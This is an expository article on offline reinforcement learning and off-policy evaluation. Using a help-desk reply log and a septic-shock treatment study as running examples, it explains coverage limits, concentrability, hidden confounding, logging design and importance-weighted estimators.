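# Learning from logged rewards when no new checks can be run: the limits of offline reinforcement learning

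## What a log of rewards contains and what a new check would add

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that trains a decision rule using rewards, numbers that measure how well each decision turned out. Usually a program acts, collects the reward, adjusts its rule and acts again. In offline reinforcement learning, the program can't act while it learns. It has to produce the best rule it can from a fixed record of decisions that people or other programs made in the past and the rewards those decisions earned. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compare this record to the training set in supervised learning, where a program learns from labelled examples. The comparison is only partial, because each line in the log contains the score of the decision that was made rather than the right answer.

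### States, actions, rewards and policies

A customer writes to a help desk with a problem, the desk sends one of several prepared replies, and a member of staff later notes whether the reply solved the problem. The *state* is the customer's message and anything else the desk knows about the customer. The *action* is the reply, and the *reward* is the note, 1 for solved and 0 for unsolved. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, usually written $\pi(a \mid s)$. "Always send reply A" is a policy, and so is a language model, which assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt.

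Many problems involve a chain of decisions. A doctor chooses a drug, watches how the patient responds, and chooses again. One such run from start to finish is an *episode* (the literature also says "trajectory"). The quality of a policy is the total reward it earns in an average episode:

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\right]$$

Here $\tau$ is an episode that the policy $\pi$ produces, $r(s_t, a_t)$ is the reward at step $t$, and $\gamma \le 1$ is a discount factor that can make later rewards count for less. At the help desk, an episode has one step, so $J(\pi)$ is the share of customers whose problem the policy solves.

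The *behaviour policy* is the policy that was in use when the log was recorded. It need not be a program, and in hospital records it is the physicians' habits. The *target policy* is the one someone wants to evaluate or learn.

*Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits* (2019) lists four entries that a well-kept log has for each decision: the context (the state), the chosen action, the reward, and the probability with which the system chose that action. Analysts need this probability, called the *propensity*, to compute importance weights, which correct for the behaviour policy's preferences. On a busy website, the click arrives long after the server has picked what to show, so the system has to record the reward separately and join it to the decision afterwards. Business rules may also override the action that the policy first chose. If the log then records the final action with the original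 probability, that probability is for a different action.

A log of this kind contains rewards only for the actions taken. In *Counterfactual Risk Minimization*, Swaminathan and Joachims (2015) point out that the data are therefore biased, because they over-represent the actions the old system favoured, and incomplete, because they lack feedback on the alternatives. More data from the same system may not help with either problem.

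### The help-desk log

Suppose the desk has logged 1,000 replies to one common kind of question, and that three replies were available.

| Reply | Times sent | Problems solved | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900 | 450 | 50% |
| B | 100 | 80 | 80% |
| C | 0 | – | unknown |

Suppose also that the desk's software chose the reply at random, A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, regardless of who was writing. This assumption holds unless a later example changes it.

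The manager wants to know what would happen if the desk always sent B. The obvious guess is 80%, based on only 100 customers. She might also consider a policy that sends A and B equally often, which nobody has run. Reply C might be the best of the three, but the table has no number for it.

The lottery matters because if staff had picked the replies themselves and saved B for the easy customers, part of that 80% would be due to the customers rather than the reply. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (Rawat, 2026) points out that "off-policy" means only that the rule under study differs from the rule that produced the data. Reading the result as what *would* happen under the new rule takes further assumptions, chiefly that nothing outside the recorded history influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. A lottery meets that assumption by design, but it usually fails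 when staff choose the replies.

Real help desks now face the question on a larger scale, because a language model writes its own replies instead of choosing from a short list, and nearly all of those replies are in the position of reply C. *Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes how a customer-support agent, built on a 27-billion-parameter language model, was trained on 4,270 historical support conversations. The developers used another 500 past conversations to choose between versions of the agent. They then compared candidate versions with the existing bot on live customers, measuring how many requests each one automated and how much operator time it took.

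### Why there may be nothing but the log

The most obvious reason not to run new checks is danger. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the examples of a robot, which cannot safely crash thousands of times, and a network controller, which cannot deliberately overload a production backbone to find a better route. In medicine, as Levine and colleagues note, clinicians hesitate to let even a fully trained policy treat a patient, and using a half-trained one would be unacceptable. In other settings, new checks cost too much or take too long. A chatbot that learns by conversation, for example, needs more live people to talk to than most projects can afford.

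Sometimes a trial is impossible in principle. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a hospital cannot run new experiments on past patients. In other cases the source of the rewards is gone, because the company withdrew the product or because the raters who scored the answers left and nobody recorded exactly what they were looking for.

Old data can also be worth reusing even where new trials are easy to run. Levine and colleagues imagine a kitchen robot that has made one soup with onions and meat and another with carrots and cucumbers. It could plausibly learn to make onion and carrot soup from those records alone.

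Researchers recently used both a log and a trial to study nearly the same question in intensive care. In septic shock, an infection makes blood pressure collapse. Doctors give norepinephrine to raise it and add a second drug, vasopressin, if the norepinephrine dose keeps climbing, but the best time to add it is uncertain. In 2025 Kalitmouttou and colleagues published OVISS, a study of more than 14,000 patients that used reinforcement learning to find that time. According to *ABC'S of AI*, a guide for clinicians, the study projected fewer deaths if the model had guided the decision (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91). The review *Optimizing Timing and Dose of Starting Norepinephrine and Vasopressin in Septic Shock* reports that the learned policy started vasopressin earlier than the doctors had, at a median norepinephrine dose of about 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute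 rather than 0.37.

A later randomised trial covered 3,959 patients in 13 US hospitals, according to Quotidiano Sanità's *Shock settico. Anticipare la vasopressina non migliora sopravvivenza e recupero* (2026). Starting vasopressin earlier improved neither mortality nor the other outcomes, as Deutsches Ärzteblatt's *Septischer Schock* (2026) reported in November. This counts against the simple idea that earlier is better, and the evidence comes from outcomes that nobody could have extracted from the old records. It does not refute the OVISS projection, because the learned policy chose when to start for each patient, whereas what appears to be the trial's protocol, *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, compares two fixed thresholds, 0.1 and 0.4. Researchers in the area tend to acknowledge the limits of old records. *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration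 in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning* presents a steroid policy learned from hospital databases as a source of hypotheses and leaves its clinical effect to prospective trials.

### Imitation, off-policy learning and online learning

Several related methods with overlapping names also learn from recorded behaviour. They differ in whether the learner uses rewards and whether new data keep arriving.

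| Method | Uses the rewards? | New data during training? |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation (behavioural cloning) | No | No |
| Offline reinforcement learning | Yes | No |
| Off-policy learning with interaction | Yes | Yes, added to data from older policies |
| Online learning, in its classic form | Yes | Yes, from the current policy |

Behavioural cloning trains a policy to reproduce the logged actions. At the help desk, a perfect clone would send A nine times out of ten, because the desk did, and deleting the column of outcomes would not change that. Cloning is sensible when the people in the log were good at their jobs. Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *When Should We Prefer Offline Reinforcement Learning Over Behavioral Cloning?*, show that with an expert's data and no further assumptions about the task, offline reinforcement learning has no advantage, because the errors come from states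 missing from the data, which neither method has information about. The rewards are useful when the log mixes good and bad decisions, especially in long tasks. An intermediate option is to discard the worst episodes and clone the rest.

"Off-policy" and "offline" are easier to confuse. An off-policy algorithm can learn from actions chosen by a different policy, while an offline algorithm learns from a fixed log and gets no new data. Most off-policy algorithms store old experience in a buffer and keep adding to it. Levine and colleagues turn Q-learning, a standard off-policy algorithm, into an offline one by filling its buffer with the log and setting the number of new samples to zero, though the resulting algorithm often performs poorly. A learner that can interact will eventually try an action it overrates and observe a lower reward than it predicted. Offline, the mistaken estimate can go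 uncorrected until deployment. Older papers call the offline case "batch reinforcement learning". *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on the subject, avoids that term because it can also refer to methods that collect one batch after another.

### New answers are not the same as new information

When a robot tries a new action, it also learns the action's reward. With a language model, these are separate steps. The model can write a million new answers overnight at modest cost, but finding out how good they are is hard. So we need to know where the scores come from as well as whether training uses new answers.

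In the simplest situation, the answers and their scores are fixed before training starts, and training uses only those pairs. The help desk with its 1,000 replies is an example.

Alternatively, the developer uses the log to train a *reward model*, which predicts the score of any answer, including one that nobody has sent. The language model then writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and training raises the probability of those that score well. Mechanically, this is online learning, but no customer has read the new answers.

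The remaining possibility is a *new check*, a fresh measurement of the true reward. The desk could send reply C to some customers and record the results. Websites routinely do this in A/B tests, which deploy the candidate systems side by side. For some tasks, a program can measure the reward by comparing a mathematical answer with a key or running code against tests. *Tulu 3* (2024), which introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards", describes this approach as replacing the reward model with a verification function.

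Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran all of these arrangements in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*. They trained the same 8-billion-parameter model on answers generated before training began and on answers generated during training. A reward model scored answers to open-ended instructions, and an answer-matching program scored answers to mathematics problems.

Only the new check adds information about the true reward. Suppose two help desks have identical logs, but reply C would solve 10% of problems at one and 90% at the other. A reward model fitted to the log gives C the same score at both desks. If that score is high, training will push both desks towards C equally, even though it would rarely work at one of them. Scoring C another ten thousand times would not show which desk is which, but sending it to twenty customers almost certainly would.

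Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make the general point with a result from information theory, the data processing inequality. Write $r^*$ for the true reward, $D$ for the log and $\hat r$ for the reward model. Since the developer computes $\hat r$ from $D$,

$$I(r^*; \hat r) \le I(r^*; D)$$

where $I$, the mutual information, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. Passing the log through a reward model can lose information about $r^*$ and cannot add any. Sampling answers and scoring them with $\hat r$ is further computation plus some random draws, so the same ceiling applies to everything downstream. One qualification is needed in practice. A reward model usually starts life as a pretrained language model, and what it absorbed from other text may help it guess sensibly about reply C. That knowledge was there before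 training began, though, and sampling does not add to it either.

Reward models can still help. Swamy and colleagues observe that training with one regularly beats training directly on the same data. The explanation they find best supported is that judging an answer is often easier to learn than writing one. If so, the gain comes from making better use of the log.

A new score adds information only if it depends on whether the answer being scored is right. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) includes a training condition in which a fair coin toss decides the reward for each new answer, so the rewards are new but unrelated to correctness. The paper contrasts this with a checker that rewards only wrong answers, whose scores still depend on correctness.

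A log of rewards contains scores only for the answers in it. An answer key is also a fixed record, but with a program that can recognise equivalent forms such as 2/4 and 1/2, it can be used to score any answer to its question, including answers that nobody has thought of yet.

How accurate such a check is depends on what the designer wanted. *Checking the Checkers* (2026) separates the reward the designer intends from the reward the program emits, and gives the example of a correct answer reached through faulty steps. Rewarding that answer is right if the designer wants correct answers, but an error if the designer wants sound reasoning. Many tasks have no such program. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) limits such programs to outputs that someone can verify objectively, and adds that even there correct answers may be rare enough to leave little to learn from. A help desk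 could write a rule that tests whether a reply contains a working password-reset link, but it would have to find out from the customer whether they got back into the account.

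## Coverage: which questions the log can answer

Once the desk can no longer ask its customers anything, what it can learn depends on which replies it sent before then. No method of analysis will help with replies it never sent, and the argument for this is short.

### Two worlds with the same log

The two help desks with identical logs can be seen as two possible worlds that differ only in how often reply C solves the problem, which is 10% of the time at one and 90% at the other.

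1. Each line of the log comes about in three steps: a customer arrives, the behaviour policy picks a reply, and the reply solves the problem or doesn't. A reply's success rate matters only at the third step, and only if the policy picked that reply.
2. Both worlds have the same customers, the same behaviour policy and the same success rates for A and B.
3. The behaviour policy never picks C. Any particular log is therefore exactly as probable in one world as in the other, however long it is.
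4. A method of analysis has the log as its input, plus perhaps some random numbers of its own. It therefore gives the same answer in both worlds, or the same spread of answers.
5. The correct answers differ, so the method is wrong in at least one of the worlds.

The fourth step also applies to methods that nobody has invented yet, and we can calculate how much they must lose in the worst case. Suppose a method recommends sending C with probability $p$ and B otherwise. Since B solves 80% of problems, the method loses $0.7p$ in the world where C is poor and $0.1(1-p)$ in the world where C is excellent. The larger of these two losses is smallest at $p = 1/8$, where the method still solves almost nine fewer problems per hundred customers than always sending the better option would. More data from the same log would not reduce this loss.

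Econometricians call this a problem of identification, which Rawat describes as whether data can distinguish the true model from alternatives that would look the same. *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap* (Khan, Saveski and Ugander, 2023) treats unlogged actions in these terms. It calls a possible world "consistent" with the true one if the two agree on who arrives and on the outcomes of every action the behaviour policy could have taken. Only knowledge from outside the log can rule out a world that is consistent in this sense.

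### What it takes to narrow the interval

If we know only that a success rate lies between 0 and 1, reply C's rate may be anything in that range. The interval is narrower for a policy that sends C only some of the time. Suppose a policy sends B to half the customers and C to the other half. The customers who get B contribute $0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.4$ to its success rate, and those who get C contribute somewhere between 0 and 0.5, so the policy solves between 40% and 90% of problems. Khan and colleagues split the value of any policy in the same way, into a part they can identify from the log and a part they can only bound. When rewards are bounded, the result is a version of the bounds that the economist Charles Manski published in 1990.

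Getting a narrower interval requires a further assumption. Suppose someone who knows the replies well places them on a line according to how much step-by-step guidance they give, with A at 0, C at 0.4 and B at 0.6. Suppose also that success rates cannot change too quickly along this line:

$$|q(a) - q(a')| \le L \, d(a, a')$$

Here $q(a)$ is the success rate of reply $a$, $d$ is the distance between two replies, and $L$ is the fastest change allowed. Mathematicians call this a Lipschitz condition. Treating the logged rates of 50% and 80% as exact, it gives these intervals:

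| Assumed $L$ | Possible success rates for C |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | exactly 70% |
| 1 | 60% to 90% |
| 2 | 40% to 100% |
| 4 | 0% to 100% |

$L$ must be at least 0.5, because A and B differ by 0.3 over a distance of 0.6. So the log can rule out an assumed $L$ that is too small, but it can't confirm that one is large enough, because that depends on C. The distances, like $L$, are a person's judgement.

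Khan and colleagues apply the condition to similar customers rather than similar replies, but the assumption has the same source. They advise using knowledge of the field to choose the distance measure, then varying $L$ to see how much the conclusion depends on it. A model fitted to the log would give a single number for C, perhaps 70%, but trusting that number means assuming that the model extrapolates correctly, which can't be checked from the log either.

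Someone who has to choose a policy, rather than just evaluate one, also needs a rule for actions like C. *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* (Sachdeva, Su and Joachims, 2020) shows that standard methods can fail catastrophically on logs with such gaps. It examines three remedies: removing the unlogged actions, extrapolating their rewards, or restricting which policies the learner may choose. Removing C is the simplest, but it gives up the most reward if C is excellent.

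### Coverage and the concentrability coefficient

Reply B is in the log, but only a hundred times. To say how well a log supports a policy, we need a measure with more grades than present and absent. *Coverage* is the degree to which the log contains the situations and actions that a policy would produce, and the usual measure of it is the *concentrability coefficient*:

$$C^{\pi} = \max_{s,a} \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

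The numerator is how often policy $\pi$ would visit state $s$ and take action $a$, and the denominator is how often the log's source produces that pair. (The coefficient C is unrelated to reply C.) A coefficient of 1 means that the log matches the data the policy itself would produce. The help desk has only one kind of question, so its coefficient is the largest ratio, across all replies, of the policy's probability of giving a reply to the desk's probability of giving it.

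| Policy | Largest ratio | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1 / 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Always B | 1 / 0.1 | 10 |
| A and B equally often | 0.5 / 0.1 | 5 |
| B and C equally often | 0.5 / 0 | infinite |

For "always B", the coefficient of 10 means that only about one logged line in ten is useful. A desk that always chose B would have learned as much about B from 100 customers as this one did from 1,000.

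The coefficient grows quickly when decisions are made in sequence. Suppose a conversation takes three replies, and at each turn the software picks the more helpful type of reply with probability 0.1. Only one logged conversation in a thousand uses the helpful type throughout, so a policy that always uses it has a coefficient of 1,000 after three turns and ten billion after ten.

Older theory often required good coverage of every policy, meaning that the largest $C^{\pi}$ over all possible policies had to be small. At the help desk, this largest value is 10 if A and B are the only possible replies and infinite if C is also allowed. Che (2025), in *A Tutorial*, explains why the requirement is hard to meet. In the board game Go, almost every position is reachable under some policy. A log spread evenly over all positions and moves would cover them all, but the coefficient and the amount of data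 needed would then grow with the number of positions.

### When covering the best policy is enough

Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning*, prove that a learner can often manage with much less. Their result concerns problems small enough to list every state and action in a table, and it assumes that the logged lines are independent draws. Write $C^*$ for the coefficient of the best policy alone, $S$ for the number of states and $N$ for the number of logged decisions. Up to logarithmic factors, the learned policy $\hat\pi$ falls short of the best policy $\pi^*$ by an average of at most about

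$$J(\pi^*) - J(\hat\pi) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{S\,C^*}{(1-\gamma)^5 N}}$$

The algorithm behind the formula lowers an action's estimated value more the less often the log contains it, so that a rare action doesn't look best because of a few lucky rewards. To come within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy, the learner needs about $S\,C^*/((1-\gamma)^5\varepsilon^2)$ logged decisions. This number doesn't depend on how well the log covers bad policies, but ten times worse coverage of the best policy takes ten times the data. Long tasks also need much more data, since the factor $1/(1-\gamma)^5$ is 100,000 when $\gamma = 0.9$. Rashidinejad and colleagues think a finer analysis would reduce the power from five to three, which would match the lower bound they prove. They also show that no algorithm can avoid the dependence on coverage in the simplest case, with a single state and $C^*$ of at least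 2, where none can guarantee a loss smaller than the order of $\sqrt{C^*/N}$.

For that case they also give a bound with explicit constants. For the help desk, with three replies, 1,000 lines and a coefficient of 10, it guarantees with 90% probability that the chosen reply is at most 44 percentage points worse than B. That guarantee is very weak, but with 100,000 lines the figure drops to about 4 points. Worst-case bounds are usually cautious, and an analyst who saw A succeed 450 times in 900 and B 80 times in 100 would already be fairly sure that B is better.

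The harder problem is that the log doesn't contain enough information to determine $C^*$. In one of the two worlds, C solves 10% of problems, so B is the best reply and $C^*$ is 10; in the other, C solves 90%, so C is the best reply and $C^*$ is infinite. Rashidinejad and colleagues also give a more modest guarantee that holds in both worlds: the algorithm does nearly as well as any policy that the log covers. The manager can therefore be confident of roughly matching B, but she can't tell whether B is the best she could do. The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* recommends estimating coverage before acting on a learned policy and, where coverage is poor, reporting an interval for the policy's value and delaying deployment until more data arrive.

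The result also depends on having few enough states to list in a table. When there are too many and the learner has to generalise between them, even good coverage may not be enough. Training language models on human preferences needs its own coverage conditions.

### Behaviour policies that never vary

An action can be missing from a log by chance or because its probability was zero. If the desk's software had given reply C a probability of one in a thousand, there would have been a 37% chance of serving 1,000 customers without sending it once. A longer log would eventually include the reply in that case, but not if its probability was zero. The count is zero in both cases, so we need the recorded propensities to distinguish them.

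Many systems score the options and always take the top one, which gives every other action a probability of zero. Tanaka, Muroi and colleagues (2026), in *Off-Policy Evaluation for Ranking Policies under Deterministic Logging Policies*, note that large commercial systems often work this way, because randomising over a huge number of options is inefficient and risky. A chatbot that always picks its most probable next word does the same.

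Such a log can look well covered when it isn't. Suppose the desk sends B whenever a customer's message is under 100 words and A otherwise. Both replies may appear thousands of times, but no customer with a long message ever received B, so the coefficient for "always B" is infinite.

Tanaka and colleagues consider a shop that can show three products in six possible orders. The old policy always shows the same order, and the new one would use that order only 10% of the time. The standard way to evaluate the new policy is to multiply each logged reward by an importance weight, which is the new policy's probability of the logged action divided by the old one's. The logged order has a weight of 0.1. The other five have no logged rewards, and calculating their weights would require dividing by zero. The estimate therefore assigns them zero reward, even though the new policy would use them 90% of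 the time. Their theorem shows that the estimate is too low by exactly the amount the new policy would have earned from the missing orders, regardless of the size of the log.

At the help desk, the same calculation for "half B, half C" gives 40%, the bottom of the 40% to 90% interval. More data would make that 40% look more precise, and a manager who saw it without the interval would mistake the worst case for an estimate.

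Two methods partly solve this problem. The smoothness condition of Khan and colleagues is useful near the 100-word threshold, since customers who write 95 words are probably much like those who write 105. It is little help for someone who writes 600, so the interval there is wider. Tanaka and colleagues use the randomness in what customers click, which exists even when the shop always shows the same list. They replace the ratio of display probabilities with the ratio of click probabilities, and in their example this gives all three products a usable weight (0.69, 0.78 and 2.4).

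The estimate is unbiased if two conditions hold. Every product that customers might click under the new policy must have some chance of a click under the old one, and what a customer does after clicking must depend only on that product, not on the rest of the list. The method also needs the true click probabilities, which practitioners have to estimate. In the paper's experiments, the method was much less biased than the standard estimators. But it can't help with a product that the shop never displayed, and it is no use at the help desk, where each customer sees a single reply.

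### When whoever chose the action knew more than the log contains

So far, the lottery has kept the logged success rates fair. Suppose instead that the staff chose the replies and saved B for easy problems, without writing down which problems were easy. The following figures would produce exactly the table in the desk's log:

| | Easy problems | Hard problems | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent A | 450 | 450 | 360 + 90 = 450 |
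| Sent B | 100 | 0 | 80 |

Suppose that both replies solve 80% of the easy problems and 20% of the hard ones. B is then no better than A, and sending it to everyone would solve 53% of problems, not 80%. Again, two different worlds would produce the same log, but this time the uncertainty is about a reply that the desk sent a hundred times. Statisticians call the missing variable, difficulty, a *hidden confounder* because it influenced both the choice of action and the outcome. Ten times as much data would give the same misleading 80%, only more precisely.

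If the staff had recorded the difficulty of each problem, the analyst could compare customers whose problems were equally hard. She would also see that nobody had ever sent B to a customer with a hard problem. Difficulty would no longer be a hidden confounder, but the log would still have a gap in coverage, so she could conclude only that "always B" would succeed between 44% and 89% of the time.

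Public records of how people use language models have this problem, because users pick the model themselves. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2026) gives the example of a reader who likes short summaries, chooses a model known for them, and then rates it highly. Differences in average ratings between models therefore partly reflect differences between their users. In programming, the difficulty of the code may affect both which assistant a developer chooses and whether its fix works.

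Jin and Syrgkanis propose combining the log with two other sources. One is a small experiment that assigns models to users at random. The other is replay, in which the developer runs every candidate model on stored prompts to see what it would have written. They prove that the experiment and the replay together are enough to determine how well each model would do:

$$q(x,a) = \mathbb{E}_{m \sim p(\cdot \mid x,a)}\big[r^*(x,m)\big]$$

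Model $a$'s value on prompt $x$ is the rating $r^*$ that users in the experiment give to answers like the model's, averaged over the answers $m$ it would write. Replay supplies the answers and the experiment supplies the ratings. The formula doesn't use the log. Logged data can make the estimates less noisy, but no amount of it would identify the value without the randomised ratings.

Some of the theorem's conditions are demanding. The experiment still has to cover the kinds of answer that the replayed models write. Also, once the prompt is fixed, a user's unrecorded traits must not affect the answer. This second condition is reasonable for a single question, but it fails in a long conversation, where the user's reactions shape what the model writes next.

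Jin and Syrgkanis used 48 difficult news articles to test how much the log adds. Twenty models had summarized the articles, and a language model had scored the summaries. They then simulated four types of user who chose models partly according to their different tastes. Each method had to recommend a model for articles it had not seen. The table gives each method's average shortfall from the best possible choice. Scores run from 0 to 1.

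| Logged ratings | Randomised ratings | Experiment alone | Log alone | Both pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 20 | 0.0170 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 2,000 | 200 | 0.0121 | 0.0128 | 0.0128 |
| 20,000 | 20 | 0.0140 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |
| 20,000 | 200 | 0.0118 | 0.0123 | 0.0120 |

With 20 randomised ratings, adding the log clearly helped. With 200, the experiment did slightly better without it. The confounded log also did surprisingly well alone, apparently because the users' tastes did not much change which model was best. The log alone no longer did so well when the researchers changed the scoring so that only summaries rated around 0.9 or higher earned much credit. Averaged over the same four settings, the shortfall was then 0.038 for the experiment alone, 0.042 for the pooled method and about 0.048 for the log alone. So hidden confounding may do little harm in some cases, but someone who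 has only the log can't tell whether theirs is one of them.

### What to record while checks are still possible

Most of these problems are easy to prevent while the log is being collected but can't be repaired afterwards. Besides the propensities, the log should include some randomly chosen actions and record everything the person or program choosing the action could see, such as the staff's impression of difficulty. For a language model, this context includes the full prompt with any retrieved documents and tool outputs, since Jin and Syrgkanis's replay needs them.

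How to randomise is the subject of Douglas, Persson and Provost (2026), in *Logging Policy Design for Off-Policy Evaluation*. They look for the behaviour policy that makes later estimates as accurate as possible, and the answer depends on what the designer knows beforehand. A designer who knows nothing about either the rewards or the policies that someone will later want to evaluate should choose uniformly at random, because this gives the smallest worst-case error. If she knows the target policy but not the rewards, the best plan is to run that policy. If she knows both, she should choose each action with probability proportional to

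$$\pi_t(a \mid x)\,\sqrt{q(x,a)}$$

where $\pi_t$ is the target policy and $q(x,a)$ is the chance of success. To evaluate "A and B equally often", the desk would send A to 44% of customers and B to 56%. Successes contribute most of the noise in this kind of estimate, so it pays to collect more data where they are common.

Logging can require far fewer observations when rough predictions of reward help choose which items to log. Douglas and colleagues simulated a platform with 10,000 items to recommend and a target policy that used only the ten best. Logging only the ten items with the highest predicted reward gave as accurate an estimate from 1,000 observations as uniform logging did from 100,000. This was a favourable case, because those ten items were nearly the same as the ones the target policy used. When predictions are very noisy, relying on them can be worse than choosing items at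 random, and the paper recommends pulling the predictions towards their average before using them.

A log designed for one question can be useless for another. If the desk records only what it needs to evaluate B, nobody can learn about C from the log. When future policies are unknown, Douglas and colleagues recommend a compromise in which the desk favours actions that look good but still tries the others. One version makes each action's probability proportional to its predicted reward raised to some power. With a power of 1 and a guess of 50% for C, the desk would send A, B and C to about 28%, 44% and 28% of customers.

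Keeping every action possible added little error in the simulation with 100,000 actions. With 1,000 observations, the best power rule had a mean squared error of 0.000050, against 0.000039 for the best rule that dropped all but the top few hundred actions. With 100,000 observations, their errors were almost identical. The power rule looks like the better choice for a log that will be used to answer questions nobody has asked yet.

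Randomising also means that some customers receive worse replies. *Safe Exploration for Efficient Policy Evaluation and Comparison* (2022) addresses the design problem under a safety limit, such as keeping average reward during logging at or above a set fraction of its current level. The desk now solves 53% of problems. If the manager will accept a drop to 90% of that, she can send C to one customer in ten even if C never works.

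She may not need to randomise the rest. *Combining Online Learning and Offline Learning for Contextual Bandits with Deficient Support* (Tran-The, Gupta and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that uses the old log for the actions it supports and new trials only for those it doesn't. Here, that means sending C to the next hundred customers the safety limit allows. Their outcomes would give C's success rate to within about ten percentage points, whereas the thousand lines already in the log are consistent with any rate from 0 to 100%.

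## Estimating the value of a policy that was never run

If the log covers a policy, an analyst can estimate what that policy would earn. This is called *off-policy evaluation*. At the help desk, counting is enough because there is one kind of question and one fixed lottery. B solved 80 of its 100 problems, so its estimated success rate is 80%. In most real logs, the probability of each reply varies from customer to customer, and the policy under study also treats customers differently. A simple count then does not separate the quality of a reply from the kind of customer who received it. Analysts can correct for this by reweighting the logged rewards, predicting the missing ones, or both.

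*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* points out that evaluating a policy requires only that the log cover that policy, so a log that covers too little to find the best policy may still be good enough to evaluate a particular one.

### Weighting the logged rewards

Write $x_i$, $a_i$ and $r_i$ for the customer, reply and reward on line $i$, $\pi_0(a \mid x)$ for the propensity, and $\pi$ for the target policy. *Inverse propensity scoring* (IPS) multiplies each reward by its importance weight $w_i$, which is $\pi(a_i \mid x_i)$ divided by the propensity $\pi_0(a_i \mid x_i)$, and takes the average:

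$$\hat V_{\text{IPS}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i r_i$$

If the target policy would send a reply ten times as often as the desk did, each logged use of that reply counts ten times. *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) traces this weighting to a 1952 paper on sampling by the statisticians Horvitz and Thompson.

The estimate is unbiased, which means that it would be right on average over many logs. To see why, take one customer $x$ and let $q(x,a)$ be the average reward of reply $a$ for that customer. The desk picks $a$ with probability $\pi_0(a \mid x)$, so the expected weighted reward is

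$$\sum_a \pi_0(a \mid x)\,\frac{\pi(a \mid x)}{\pi_0(a \mid x)}\,q(x,a) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x)\,q(x,a)$$

The right-hand side is what the target policy would earn from this customer, and averaging over customers gives the policy's value. The propensities cancel only where they are above zero, so the proof assumes *full support*, which means the behaviour policy must sometimes take every action that the target policy might take. The proof also assumes correct propensities and no hidden confounders, but it doesn't require a model of what customers want.

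For "always B", every B line has a weight of $1/0.1 = 10$ and every A line has a weight of zero. The estimate is $80 \times 10 / 1{,}000 = 0.8$, the same as the count. Its standard error, the typical distance between the estimate and the truth, follows from the spread of the weighted rewards. These equal 10 with probability 0.08 and 0 otherwise, so

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{10^2 \times 0.08 - 0.8^2}{1{,}000}} \approx 0.086$$

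If the desk had sent B to all 1,000 customers, the standard error would have been $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/1{,}000} \approx 0.013$. Since the error shrinks with the square root of the number of customers, the log would need to be about 46 times longer to give the same standard error.

### Removing the luck of the lottery

A direct trial of B on 100 problems would have had a standard error of only 0.04, less than half the IPS estimate's 0.086. The extra error comes from chance variation in how often the lottery picks B. Suppose that by chance the desk had sent B 110 times and solved 88 problems. B's success rate would still be 80%, but the IPS estimate would be $88 \times 10/1{,}000 = 0.88$, because the formula divides by 1,000 however many times B was sent.

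*Self-normalised* IPS divides by the sum of the weights instead:

$$\hat V_{\text{SNIPS}} = \frac{\sum_i w_i r_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

With 110 Bs, this gives $880/1{,}100 = 0.8$. The estimator has the same requirements as IPS. It is slightly biased because it divides one random quantity by another, but the bias shrinks as the log grows. For "always B", the standard error falls to about 0.04.

That is the error of 100 direct trials, which agrees with a common diagnostic, the *effective sample size*:

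$$\text{ESS} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The effective sample size here is $1{,}000^2/(100 \times 10^2) = 100$. For "A and B equally often", it is 360. *Counterfactual Tool Ranking under Utility, Cost, and Privilege Constraints* (2026), which compares the standard estimators on choosing tools, reports the effective sample size beside each estimate and warns when it is low. Like the estimates, it depends on which weights happened to turn up in the log.

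Another way to remove the luck is to subtract a constant $\beta$ from every reward before weighting and add it back afterwards:

$$\hat V_{\beta} = \beta + \frac{1}{n}\sum_i w_i (r_i - \beta)$$

The weights average 1 over many logs, so any $\beta$ fixed in advance leaves the estimate unbiased. Setting $\beta = 0$ gives ordinary IPS. Statisticians call the added term a *control variate*. Gupta (2025), in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking and Diffusion Models*, brings several estimators into this framework and derives the constant that minimises the variance, $\beta^* = \text{Cov}(w, wr)/\text{Var}(w)$.

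Jeunen and Gupta (2026), in *Additive Control Variates Dominate Self-Normalisation in Off-Policy Evaluation*, prove that for large logs this constant is at least as good as self-normalising. They first show that the self-normalised estimate is almost the same as $\hat V_\beta$ with $\beta$ set to the policy's true value $V$. The difference between the two is a product of two errors that each shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, so it soon becomes negligible. Self-normalising therefore amounts to choosing $\beta = V$, which is usually not the best choice, and the cost in variance is exactly

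$$\frac{1}{n}\,\frac{\left(V\,\text{Var}(w) - \text{Cov}(w, wr)\right)^2}{\text{Var}(w)}$$

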